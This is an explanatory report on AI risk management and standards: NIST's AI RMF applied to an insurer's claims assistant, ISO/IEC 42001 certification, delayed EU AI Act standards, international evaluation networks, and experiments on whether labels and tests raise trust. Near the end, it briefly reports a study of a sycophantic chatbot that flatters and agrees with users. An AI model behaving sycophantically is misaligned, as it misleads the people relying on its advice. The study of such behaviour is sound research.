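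Under Map, the insurer describes the system and its setting: what the assistant is for, who will use it, which insurance laws apply, what benefits the insurer expects, and what harm mistakes would cause. It records that the assistant can't judge photographs of damage, and that the worst likely mistake is rejecting a valid claim. It also sets its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept. In this example, it will accept wrong recommendations on at most 3% of valid claims. The insurer should then know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

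The insurer needs tests for the framework's Measure function. NIST asks organizations to start with the most significant risks, document their test sets, and write down any risks they can't measure. It also asks that people who didn't build the system help assess it. The insurer's senior adjusters pick 500 past claims that they know were valid, and the assistant wrongly recommends rejecting 10 of them, or 2%. With so few errors, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 3.6%. At a rate of 2%, the assistant would wrongly recommend rejecting 240 valid claims a year.

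The insurer also has to evaluate fairness. Fifty of the 500 claims were in Spanish, and the assistant got three of them wrong (6%), compared with seven of the other 450 (1.6%). If the true error rates were the same, at least three of the ten errors would fall among the Spanish claims by chance about 7% of the time. The insurer has reason to worry but not enough data to be sure, so it should test more claims in Spanish.

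In Manage, the insurer uses the results to make decisions. It first decides whether the assistant does its job well enough to use, and compares it with alternatives that don't involve AI. It can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each important risk. This insurer goes ahead, but sends claims in Spanish straight to an employee until it has tested the assistant on more of them. It records the remaining risks, gives customers a way to appeal, and decides who can switch the assistant off. It also monitors the assistant in use, and would return to Map and Measure if it received a cluster of complaints.

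NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". An organization can choose only the parts it needs. The Playbook, an online companion that NIST's Jesse Dunietz describes as a "how-to", suggests ways to achieve each outcome. An organization can also use a profile, which applies the framework to one setting or technology. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's home page, lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024, which would suit the insurer's assistant. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure such as power and water. Organizations can also write their own. The insurer's "current profile" might record that it has barely tested Spanish claims, and its "target profile" that it tests every language its customers use. The insurer could then plan the work needed to get from one to the other.

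### Where the insurer has to choose

Several of the outcomes under Measure need evidence that the framework doesn't provide:

| What NIST asks for | What the insurer has to choose |
|---|---|
| Performance in conditions similar to actual use | Which past claims to test and which errors to count |
| Remaining safety risk within the organization's tolerance | The tolerance, and how sure it must be of meeting it |
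| An evaluation of fairness and bias | Which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large |
| An examination of privacy risk | How to look for leaks and how many it can accept |
| A check on whether the tests themselves work | What would count as evidence that they do |

NIST leaves both the metrics and the exact thresholds to "human judgment". The insurer's measured rate of 2% is below its 3% limit, but the true rate could be above 3%, and NIST doesn't specify whether the estimate or the top of the interval has to be below the limit. A second insurer with a 1% limit would reject the same assistant, and a third might test only simple claims and get an error rate of 0.5%, yet all three could be following the framework.

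An organization's freedom to set its own risk tolerance is a bigger problem when others suffer the harm. For example, rejecting a valid claim hurts the customer and may save the insurer money. NIST encourages organizations to consult the people a system affects and tells them to follow existing legal limits, but where none exist, it asks them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves.

In 2023 NIST listed the lack of agreed ways to measure risk and trustworthiness among the main challenges, and the problem remains. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports that Dunietz acknowledged at a public discussion in May that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" evaluating older predictive systems. Stevie Bergman of NIST's AI centre added that organizations adopting AI still need a way to determine which system suits them best.

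The framework is a different kind of public good from a shared test because it provides a vocabulary and a process. An insurer and its supplier can both use "valid" to mean that evidence shows the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and the supplier can answer one set of questions for all its customers. Unlike a public test, the framework doesn't lose value with use, and it becomes more useful as more companies adopt the same terms. But it increases demand for measurements without supplying a unit or a pass mark. If each of 400 insurers responds by inventing its own test, testing will cost more in total and the results won't be comparable.

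### Adoption and legal uses

Organizations don't register with NIST to use the framework, so nobody has an exact count of its users. Surveys can't easily provide one, because an insurer that has read the framework once and one that has worked through all 72 outcomes could both truthfully say they use it.

Most evidence that organizations use the framework is indirect. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plans in 2025, a significant number of organizations called the framework a workable American standard and supported keeping it, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*. NIST has published Japanese and Arabic translations, along with "crosswalks" that match its terms to those of other frameworks. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) links the framework's 72 outcomes to a large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Saxton (2026), in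 *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched all 72 to a personal set of controls for adopting AI, and judged that those controls met 47 outcomes directly and 25 in part. A mapping can save work for a company that already follows another standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management, but it doesn't show how many companies use either one.

State legislatures have given the framework some legal weight, though less than seemed likely in 2024. Colorado's AI act of that year required organizations that used AI for important decisions about people to run a risk management program, which they could base on NIST's framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that, under the act, such a program could also show that the organization had taken reasonable care. Critics called the law complex and burdensome, and xAI, an AI developer, sued to block it. The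 state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while the court considered the case.

On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel. It drops the required risk management programs. Instead, organizations must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain unfavourable outcomes and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The new rules would mostly not affect the claims assistant anyway, because insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms generally count as compliant.

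Texas encourages companies to follow NIST's framework but doesn't require it. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. Fryc explains in *Incentives or Obligations?* that under the act, companies have an affirmative defense, a legal argument that can defeat the state's case, if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognized one. California, New York and Montana refer more generally to outside standards. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether and how they follow national and international standards. A bill in Washington State would go further than Texas's law by presuming that a company following NIST's framework complies with the law.

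Fryc also argues that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to decide whether a company was negligent. Courts do often treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. But the two decisions Fryc quotes on this point date from 2000 and 2012, long before the framework existed. They make it plausible that a judge would consider the insurer's risk records, but they don't show that any judge has.

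### Effects on outcomes

Even wide adoption wouldn't show that the framework makes AI systems better. In 2023 NIST promised to help evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published such an evaluation. NIST warned in its roadmap that its role in follow-up work would depend on resources, and IAPP notes that the agency has since lost staff and money.

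Comparing companies that use the framework with those that don't would give a misleading answer. Suppose insurers that adopt it wrongly reject 2% of valid claims and other insurers reject 4%. If careful insurers are more likely to adopt it, the same gap may have existed before 2023. A large company with 40 AI projects, for example, could run a fairer test by picking 20 at random to follow the full process, letting the rest follow its usual one, and having independent testers measure the errors in all 40. That would show what the process adds to the company's usual practice, which is close to what the test for public funding requires.

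Congress might prompt more evaluation. H.R. 8819, a 2026 House bill (text in FedScoop, 2026), calls for guidelines on federal agencies' use of AI that include performance indicators and periodic assessment. Its guidelines for agency profiles would have to be consistent with the framework.

### Vagueness and paperwork

Derrick Jackson, a security consultant, considers the framework incomplete even though it is becoming the usual American standard of care for AI governance. Phrases such as "regularly assessed" and "as necessary" leave companies a lot of discretion. A company could fill in a document for each outcome, run one weak test and describe its program as consistent with NIST's framework.

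The usual reply, that one set of rules couldn't fit every use of AI, is convincing for thresholds but less so for methods. An error rate that is tolerable in a film recommender could be disastrous in an X-ray program. But NIST's face recognition tests use a fixed method, and buyers choose their own threshold. A profile for insurance could also fix the method by defining a wrongful rejection, describing a representative sample of claims and requiring an uncertainty interval with each result. Each insurer would still set its own limit, but customers and regulators could compare wrongful rejection rates across insurers.

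Paperwork is the other common complaint. At five hours for each of the 72 outcomes and $100 an hour, the insurer would spend $36,000 on one assistant. If each wrongful rejection wastes $300 of customers' and employees' time, the 240 expected in a year waste $72,000, so the process would have to prevent half of them to pay for itself in the first year. For a tool that only sorts office mail, the same process would almost certainly cost more than it saved. A thousand organizations doing the same amount of work would spend $36 million. That spending doesn't appear in NIST's budget, but a fair estimate of the framework's net benefits has to subtract it.

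Reworked, a trade publication, argues that the framework's main benefit is getting things written down, because it moves discussions of risk out of chat messages and into a system that records the answers. Without a written limit, for example, the insurer's managers could see the 2% result and decide that 2% had always been acceptable. NIST also lets organizations do less for low-risk systems, so the mail-sorting tool needn't go through all 72 outcomes. But NIST concedes that using the framework doesn't by itself give anyone an incentive to manage risk well, and that smaller organizations may find it harder to use. The records help most when somebody with a reason to object, such as a regulator or a large customer, reads them.

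### The revision

In July 2025, the White House told NIST in its *2025 AI Action Plan* to remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change from the framework. It said this would protect free speech and keep "social engineering agendas" out of the AI that the government buys.

Version 1.0 has less to remove than the order suggests. It doesn't use the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although one of its 72 outcomes concerns the environmental impact of training and running AI models. The separate profile for generative AI does cover misinformation, so the White House may have had the companion documents in mind as well. However, one of the 19 categories in version 1.0 calls for organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks, and other passages recommend diverse teams.

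The revision has been slow. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. On the project's home page, NIST says a revision is under way but offers no draft, and none appears to be public as of early December 2026. NIST retitled its general AI page after the "Super Intelligence" order, but the page still uses the framework's old name.

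Critics can fairly cite the order as proof that a government framework is exposed to politics. A president can influence which errors NIST encourages insurers to look for, even though an insurer's error rate doesn't depend on who is president. There has been at least one other change. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a January copy of the home page, recommended a State Department profile on AI and human rights that the 2026 page doesn't mention.

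The law limits how far a revision can go. Congress requires the framework to include common definitions of fairness, bias and ethics, and the Action Plan can't repeal that requirement. NIST could delete the category on workforce diversity and still ask an insurer to compare its error rates for claims in English and Spanish. If NIST dropped that comparison too, measurement would suffer because many companies would stop looking for such gaps. Organizations that dislike the new version can keep using the old one, and a company in Texas can rely on another recognized framework for its legal defense.

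Companies are still building on version 1.0. Saxton checked the mapping of its 72 outcomes as recently as 10 November 2026. A revision that only deletes a few phrases would create little work for these companies, but if NIST also reorganizes the outcomes, everyone who has mapped them to another standard will have to redo the mapping.

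## How AI standards are written and certified

NIST offers no certificate for following the AI RMF, but a hospital can ask a software company for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a documentary standard on managing AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. To judge how much to trust the certificate, the hospital needs to know who wrote the standard, who audited the company and who checked the auditor.

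### From proposal to publication

The voting members of ISO and IEC's joint AI committee are national standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit. A new standard usually starts with a proposal from one of them. The committee takes it up if two-thirds of the members that vote are in favour and at least four or five, depending on the committee's size, promise to send experts. The experts write drafts, and members comment until they reach consensus. Consensus, as ISO defines it, requires that no important group keep up its opposition on a substantial point, but it doesn't require unanimity.

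National bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's full members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, ignoring abstentions. Suppose 30 full members and 10 other national bodies vote. If 21 full members approve, the draft meets the first condition. But if the remaining nine and two of the other bodies vote against it, 27.5% of the votes are against and the draft fails. A minority can therefore send a draft back, which makes the final text widely acceptable but slow to produce.

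The experts' employers usually pay for their time and travel. According to ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), companies in Luxembourg can join a national committee that gives them access to European and international drafting. A large company can spare someone for every meeting, but a small one or a patients' group often can't. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, gave another reason for narrow participation at the May discussion that GovCIO Media covered. She said conversations about standards often became so technical that people in other professions couldn't see how their work fitted in.

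Standards bodies recover some of their costs by selling copies of their standards. A standard sold this way is not a pure public good, because the publisher can exclude people who don't pay.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

To get a certificate, the X-ray company has to decide which parts of its business the certificate will cover, write an AI policy, and assess the risks of its systems and their likely effects on people. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving outsiders a way to report problems. The company chooses the controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others. It also has to audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

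A certification body then audits the company, first reviewing its documents and then checking whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. Certification, like testing and inspection, is a kind of conformity assessment, which means checking that something meets a standard.

The auditor checks whether the company sets targets, tests each new version and investigates complaints, but does not measure how many cases of pneumonia its program catches. A company whose program catches 80% of cases and a rival whose program catches 60% can therefore both get the certificate. The rival could even be the only one to get it, if the first company keeps poor records. The certificate is still useful because the program will change after the hospital buys it, and the hospital wants some assurance that the company will test the new versions, but the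 hospital should ask for test results as well.

A company seeking certification pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Accreditation is the usual safeguard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body checks that the certifiers meet those requirements.

| Step | Who decides | Who mostly pays |
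|---|---|---|
| Drafting the standard | Committee experts, by consensus | The experts' employers |
| Approving it | National standards bodies | Their members and buyers of standards |
| Certifying a company | The certification body | The company |
| Accrediting the certifier | An accreditation body | The certifier |

Accreditation bodies also assess one another, in an arrangement similar to the one for laboratories that calibrate electricity meters. But only another auditor can review a disputed audit, because there is no physical quantity to check it against, as there ultimately is for a meter reading.

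### Voluntary standards and legal ones

In the United States, private organizations write most standards, and companies decide whether to follow them. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use these standards, where practical, instead of writing their own. NIST coordinates the agencies and sends experts to committees, but it cannot veto a standard. A voluntary standard can gain legal force when a legislature cites it in a law or a customer puts it in a contract.

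Europe also relies on private bodies to write standards, but it gives some of them a legal function from the start. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then a "harmonised standard", and a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

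Even harmonised standards are formally voluntary because companies may show compliance in other ways, but doing without one can be expensive. The Act lets most providers of listed high-risk systems assess themselves, but a provider of certain biometric systems needs an outside assessor if it has no harmonised standard or official substitute to follow.

### Europe's missed deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission requested the high-risk standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, when they vote and comment on it, the committee can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version.

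A week later the committee sent its draft on quality management to enquiry. The draft still went through a formal approval vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. It became EN 18286, the first standard written to support the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to the standard.

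| Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Harmonised standard since October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft sent to members for enquiry in May |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft sent to enquiry in May; publication planned for January 2027 |
| General-purpose AI models | No request from the Commission as of October |

The other high-risk standards were also unfinished on 21 October, when European Parliament Research's *AI Act* last reviewed them. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission recommends a code of practice, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

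EN 18286 covers how a provider manages, controls and documents its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that it "changes everything", which is too strong for a standard that, like ISO/IEC 42001, concerns the organization rather than a model's error rate. The two standards overlap. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, reported that the European committee had declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Working separately lets European drafters fit their text more closely to the law, but companies that sell worldwide may have to satisfy two sets of requirements.

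EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the Commission's request to legal effect. The average for European standards is 6.1 years, according to the Commission's evaluation of 2024 data, cited by CEN-CENELEC. At that average pace, the remaining AI standards would arrive in mid-2029.

Because the standards were late, the EU delayed parts of the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start of the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and to late national arrangements for enforcement and assessment. Companies that prepared early had to pay for legal and technical work based on guesses about the standards, and may have to redo some of it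 when the standards appear. Job applicants rejected by biased software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

Even under the new dates, companies would have only a little over two months to use the cybersecurity standard before the rules apply. That assumes CEN and CENELEC publish the standard in January 2027 as planned, and the Commission then takes 0.7 years, its 2026 average, to publish the reference.

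In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms that it expects to cut average development time from six years to four. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the reforms include clearer deadlines, interim documents that companies could use before the full standard is ready, and "common specifications" that the Commission could adopt as a fallback. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned in *Common Specifications* that adopting such specifications before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The proposal would also make standards developed under EU law free to read. That would bring them closer to public goods, but standards bodies would need to replace any lost sales revenue.

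Speed can also make the work harder for outsiders to follow. Someone preparing a report on AI standard-setting asked the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on the AI committee, then complained to the European Ombudsman. On 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because a private committee's text can determine how companies comply with a public law.

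### NIST's zero drafts

In 2025 NIST launched a pilot program of "zero drafts" to shorten the start of the process. These are preliminary texts that NIST writes with taxpayers' money and ideas from anyone who wants to contribute. NIST then gives each text to a private standards body, which puts it through its usual drafting and votes and decides what goes into the standard. Early subjects included AI testing and the documentation of datasets and models.

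The history of EN 18286 suggests that the drafting stage before enquiry is a sensible place to save time. About 29 of the standard's 41 months passed before the draft reached enquiry. If a good starting text had saved a third of that period, the standard would have taken effect almost ten months sooner. Zero drafts also let people contribute without attending years of meetings. But they can't settle a real disagreement, and a committee may rewrite a text it had no part in drafting.

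Some of the delay comes from unsettled science. NIST's Jesse Dunietz acknowledged in May that the standards community has barely worked out how to evaluate older predictive systems, which in practice everyone still deploys. The hospital's X-ray program is one of these older systems, so the lack of settled standards extends beyond newer chatbots and agents.

### The International Network

Governments can also agree on methods without a formal standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven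 forward*, the UK government presented the change as a new focus on measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus about AI evaluations. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network agreed that evaluators should have a clear objective, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results, and report uncertainty. They should also consider different languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. Much of this is ordinary scientific practice. The open questions were harder. They included which measures to prioritize, how much to disclose, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

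A more practical guide followed in July. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to adjust their prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final test. This prevents evaluators from tuning a prompt to the questions behind their reported result, but it makes that result less precise. If a model scores 80% on a 200-question test, the 95% margin of error is about ±5.5 points. If the evaluator uses 150 of those questions for tuning and only 50 for the result, the margin doubles to about ±11. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

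The guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out how to build new tests, how to interpret results, uplift studies, and the special problems of testing agents. AISI expects the Network to give agents particular attention next. Members have already tried testing agents together, and the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes that exercise, which covered data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. Such exercises are the closest AI equivalent to the meter laboratories' round robins.

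The members also have national interests. NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that its AI centre would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. That needn't make the science worse, but it makes agreement harder when a choice of method favours one country's companies.

### One test for several countries

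Suppose the X-ray company wants to sell in ten countries, and each requires its own $200,000 test. Testing would cost $2 million. If all ten accepted the results of a single test, and nine of them added only a $50,000 check on local patients, testing would cost $650,000.

Those savings don't include the sales the company loses when testing is too expensive to justify entering a market. If it expects to earn $150,000 in one small country before testing costs, it won't pay $200,000 for testing. With the cheaper check, it would enter and make $100,000, and hospitals there would have another product to choose from.

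Mutual recognition is an agreement between countries to accept each other's tests or certificates. The United States and the EU have done this for some telecommunications equipment under a 1998 agreement. As of early December 2026, no comparable agreement appears to exist for tests of AI models. The Network's members share methods, but their July guide doesn't commit them to accept each other's results. A foreign customer may choose to trust a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate doesn't include a test score.

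The EU comes closest, since one assessment under the AI Act is supposed to open the market in all 27 member countries once the high-risk rules apply. Assessors from outside the EU can also carry out these assessments if their country has an agreement with it. To prepare for the demand, the Omnibus simplifies the approval of assessors by allowing a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for one (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

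Countries would find it harder to recognize each other's test results for AI than for telephones. The Network warns that different hosting companies can serve the same model with significantly different capabilities, so a result from one country may not apply to the version on sale in another. Countries would have to agree on how to identify the tested version and when a change requires a new test. They could start with products like X-ray software, where the task is narrow and medical tests can confirm the answers.

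### Setting a standard too early

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, was a reasonable test of language models when it appeared in 2021 but is now far too easy. If a European committee had started writing it into a standard in 2022 and taken the average 6.1 years, the standard would appear in 2028. Companies would then have a legal reason to report a score that no longer separates good models from bad ones. A company that had found a better test would have to run both.

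Defenders of early standards reply that a committee doesn't have to name a specific test. It can require companies to test every new version on fresh data, record failures and state the uncertainty, which was good advice in 2021 and still is. Process standards like these do go out of date more slowly, but partly because they leave so much unspecified. EN 18286, for example, could stay current through several generations of X-ray software and still not help a hospital choose between two programs.

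A process standard can also lock in a bad method. A committee that required the usual error bars on every score would have endorsed a formula that makes them too narrow for small tests, as Bowyer and colleagues found. The committee would do better to require a stated uncertainty and leave the formula to guidance, which NIST or the Network can revise without a formal vote of national bodies. But nobody has to follow guidance, and frequent changes to it make scores harder to compare from year to year.

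CEN and CENELEC's fast track is a compromise between the two, because the committee begins the next version as soon as it publishes the current one. Companies get a version to work with sooner, but they know it will change. For tests of accuracy, a committee can avoid much of this trouble by standardizing the definitions of errors and the rules for reporting them, and leaving the test questions and pass marks to documents that are easier to replace. NIST's face recognition tests have measured the same two kinds of error while the photographs and software changed many times.

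## Whether independent tests and standards raise trust and adoption

Supporters of public spending on AI measurement often expect it to make people trust AI more, as Anthropic did in its 2023 appeal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also argues that credible outside audits lead to wider adoption, because companies and agencies can rely on a shared assessment instead of testing AI systems themselves. If so, the benefits could be much larger than the staff time a shared test saves. The theory behind this idea is good, but there is much less evidence for it.

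### When buyers can't tell good from bad

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was the market for used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon".

Suppose half the companies in the X-ray software market sell a good program, which is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs $80,000 to supply. The other half sell a poor program, which is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70,000. That doesn't cover the good companies' costs, so they leave the market. Hospitals then realize that only poor programs are left and pay at most $40,000. Each sale now creates $10,000 of value a year, instead of the $20,000 a good program would have created.

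The market doesn't always fail like this. If at least two-thirds of the programs were good, their average value would be at least $80,000, and the good companies could stay.

A credible test can bring the good companies back without being perfect. If it passes 90% of good programs and 20% of poor ones, about 82% of passing programs are good, and hospitals will pay up to $89,000 for a passing program. But if the test passed 60% of poor programs, hospitals would pay at most $76,000, and the good companies would still stay away.

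A weak certificate can do harm because companies choose whether to apply for it. A good company with a strong reputation may not bother, while a poor one has few other ways to look reliable. If 30 of 100 good companies and 60 of 100 poor ones get the certificate, only a third of the certified companies are good, compared with 64% of the rest. A hospital that insists on the certificate would do better picking at random from all 200. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites 2009 evidence from Edelman that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

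Good sellers could also prove their quality themselves. If this takes little money or effort, the best seller publishes its results, the second-best follows to avoid looking like the worst, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that disclosure is often incomplete in practice. Sellers publish favourable results, hide bad ones, or make their products hard to compare. A common test makes these tactics harder to use.

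### Trust that a product deserves

Trust is warranted when a product does what its users expect. A good test brings users' trust closer to what the product's performance justifies, which can mean lowering it.

Suppose 100 hospitals each pay $60,000 a year for a program that makes too many mistakes to be of any value to them. Supplying it costs the seller $30,000 a year per hospital. If a public test persuades all the hospitals to cancel, they save $6 million a year and the seller loses $3 million in profit, for a net gain of $3 million. The test would still look like a failure if judged by trust or adoption, because both have fallen.

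### Experiments with labels

Some experiments have found that labels make people more willing to use AI. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them. In the largest, 846 people recruited to represent the UK population read about fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applications. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average intention to use a system was 4.04 if it had a label for trustworthy AI and 3.40 if it didn't. The two smaller experiments, which recruited people through social media and direct messages, found larger effects.

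The label also made unlabelled systems less attractive. People who also saw a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 3.03, compared with 3.32 from people who saw no labels. The label may therefore partly shift demand from unlabelled products to labelled ones. That is useful if the labelled product is better, but these products were imaginary, so the experiment couldn't test whether the trust was warranted. The label worked about as well for music recommendations as for job applications. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that people use the label as a shortcut and assume the certifier has already dealt with the risks.

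Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no clear effect. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine investing up to €100,000 through a financial adviser. Some had a human adviser, and the others had one of three versions of an automated one:

| Automated adviser | Average investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No information about quality checks | €51,700 | 3.16 |
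| Certified by TÜV, a well-known German inspection body | €54,500 | 3.06 |
| Mathematically proven to work as intended | €56,000 | 3.04 |

The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant. However, individual investments varied so much that the €2,800 gap between the certified and unchecked versions has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±€7,600, so the certificate could still have a useful effect. The wording may also matter, because people may be less persuaded by a certificate when they are told its limits. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure the adviser worked correctly, while de Almeida's participants read that experts had checked the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI.

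Surveys can make certificates look more influential than this. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing an adviser. Surveys that ask companies what stops them from adopting AI have a similar weakness, because a manager who ticks "lack of trust" may still not buy a certified product.

Patients seem to care more about performance than certificates. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between pairs of imaginary medical visits in which an AI system diagnosed a rash.

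| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| Clinician present | 18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data, compared with no information | 11.9 points |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 11.1 points |
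| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group | 11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 points |

Better-than-specialist performance had about three times the effect of FDA approval. This favours tests of accuracy over certificates for good management, such as ISO/IEC 42001, but someone still has to measure accuracy, and patients have to believe the result. The answers also suggest that people treat nondisclosure as a bad sign, since they were no more willing to choose an AI system with undisclosed training data than one trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients.

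Patients are worse at judging how strong the evidence is. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Information about regulatory approval raised patients' chance of trusting the app by 19 percentage points, and high performance instead of low raised it by 17. External validation instead of internal validation raised it by less than three. Hospitals have good reason to care about external validation, because a program can do well on data like its developer's and badly on other data. If patients rely on the approval and overlook the evidence behind it, the approving body has to check that evidence for them.

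These experiments measured what people said they would do. No participant received a real diagnosis or risked a real inheritance, and Bracic and colleagues warn that preferences in an online survey may not match real behaviour. The researchers also made sure everyone saw the information, which patients rarely get in practice.

### What people do with the information

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. Participants who saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic trusted it slightly less and were less likely to say they would return to it, but the warning had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. A bad test result might similarly lower people's opinion of a product without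 protecting them from it.

Test scores seem to help people choose between AI systems. Erlei and colleagues gave participants three kinds of task, including spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were bad and what participants could learn about them.

When people had no information about the AI systems, they used AI too little if few systems were bad and too much if many were. When they could see each system's accuracy score, they usually avoided the bad ones, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but they didn't delegate more decisions overall. In another version with many bad systems, where participants could also see a score for how well each system would generalize, they delegated only about 58% of their decisions, to systems that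 were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything.

This experiment comes closer to the hospital's problem than the label studies do, and it suggests that a shared test would improve buyers' choices more than it would increase adoption. It covers only buyers, though. The researchers fixed the share of bad systems, so they couldn't see whether good sellers would leave the market or come back.

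### Certificates in other markets

Studies of real markets show that both buyers and sellers respond to public ratings. In research Erlei and colleagues review, prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and moved customers toward the better ones. Makers of healthy food often disclosed nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often didn't. Mandatory labels shifted demand by exposing the difference.

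Public report cards in health care also changed patients' choices, but they encouraged providers to be selective about which patients they treated. A company that makes software for reading X-rays could similarly game a test by declaring its program unsuitable for blurry scans. The test's designers would need to report how many scans each program refused to read.

Buyers can also misunderstand what a certificate covers. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of a web seal that was meant to certify a seller's business and security practices, but made shoppers expect better products. A hospital could likewise mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for proof that an AI system is accurate.

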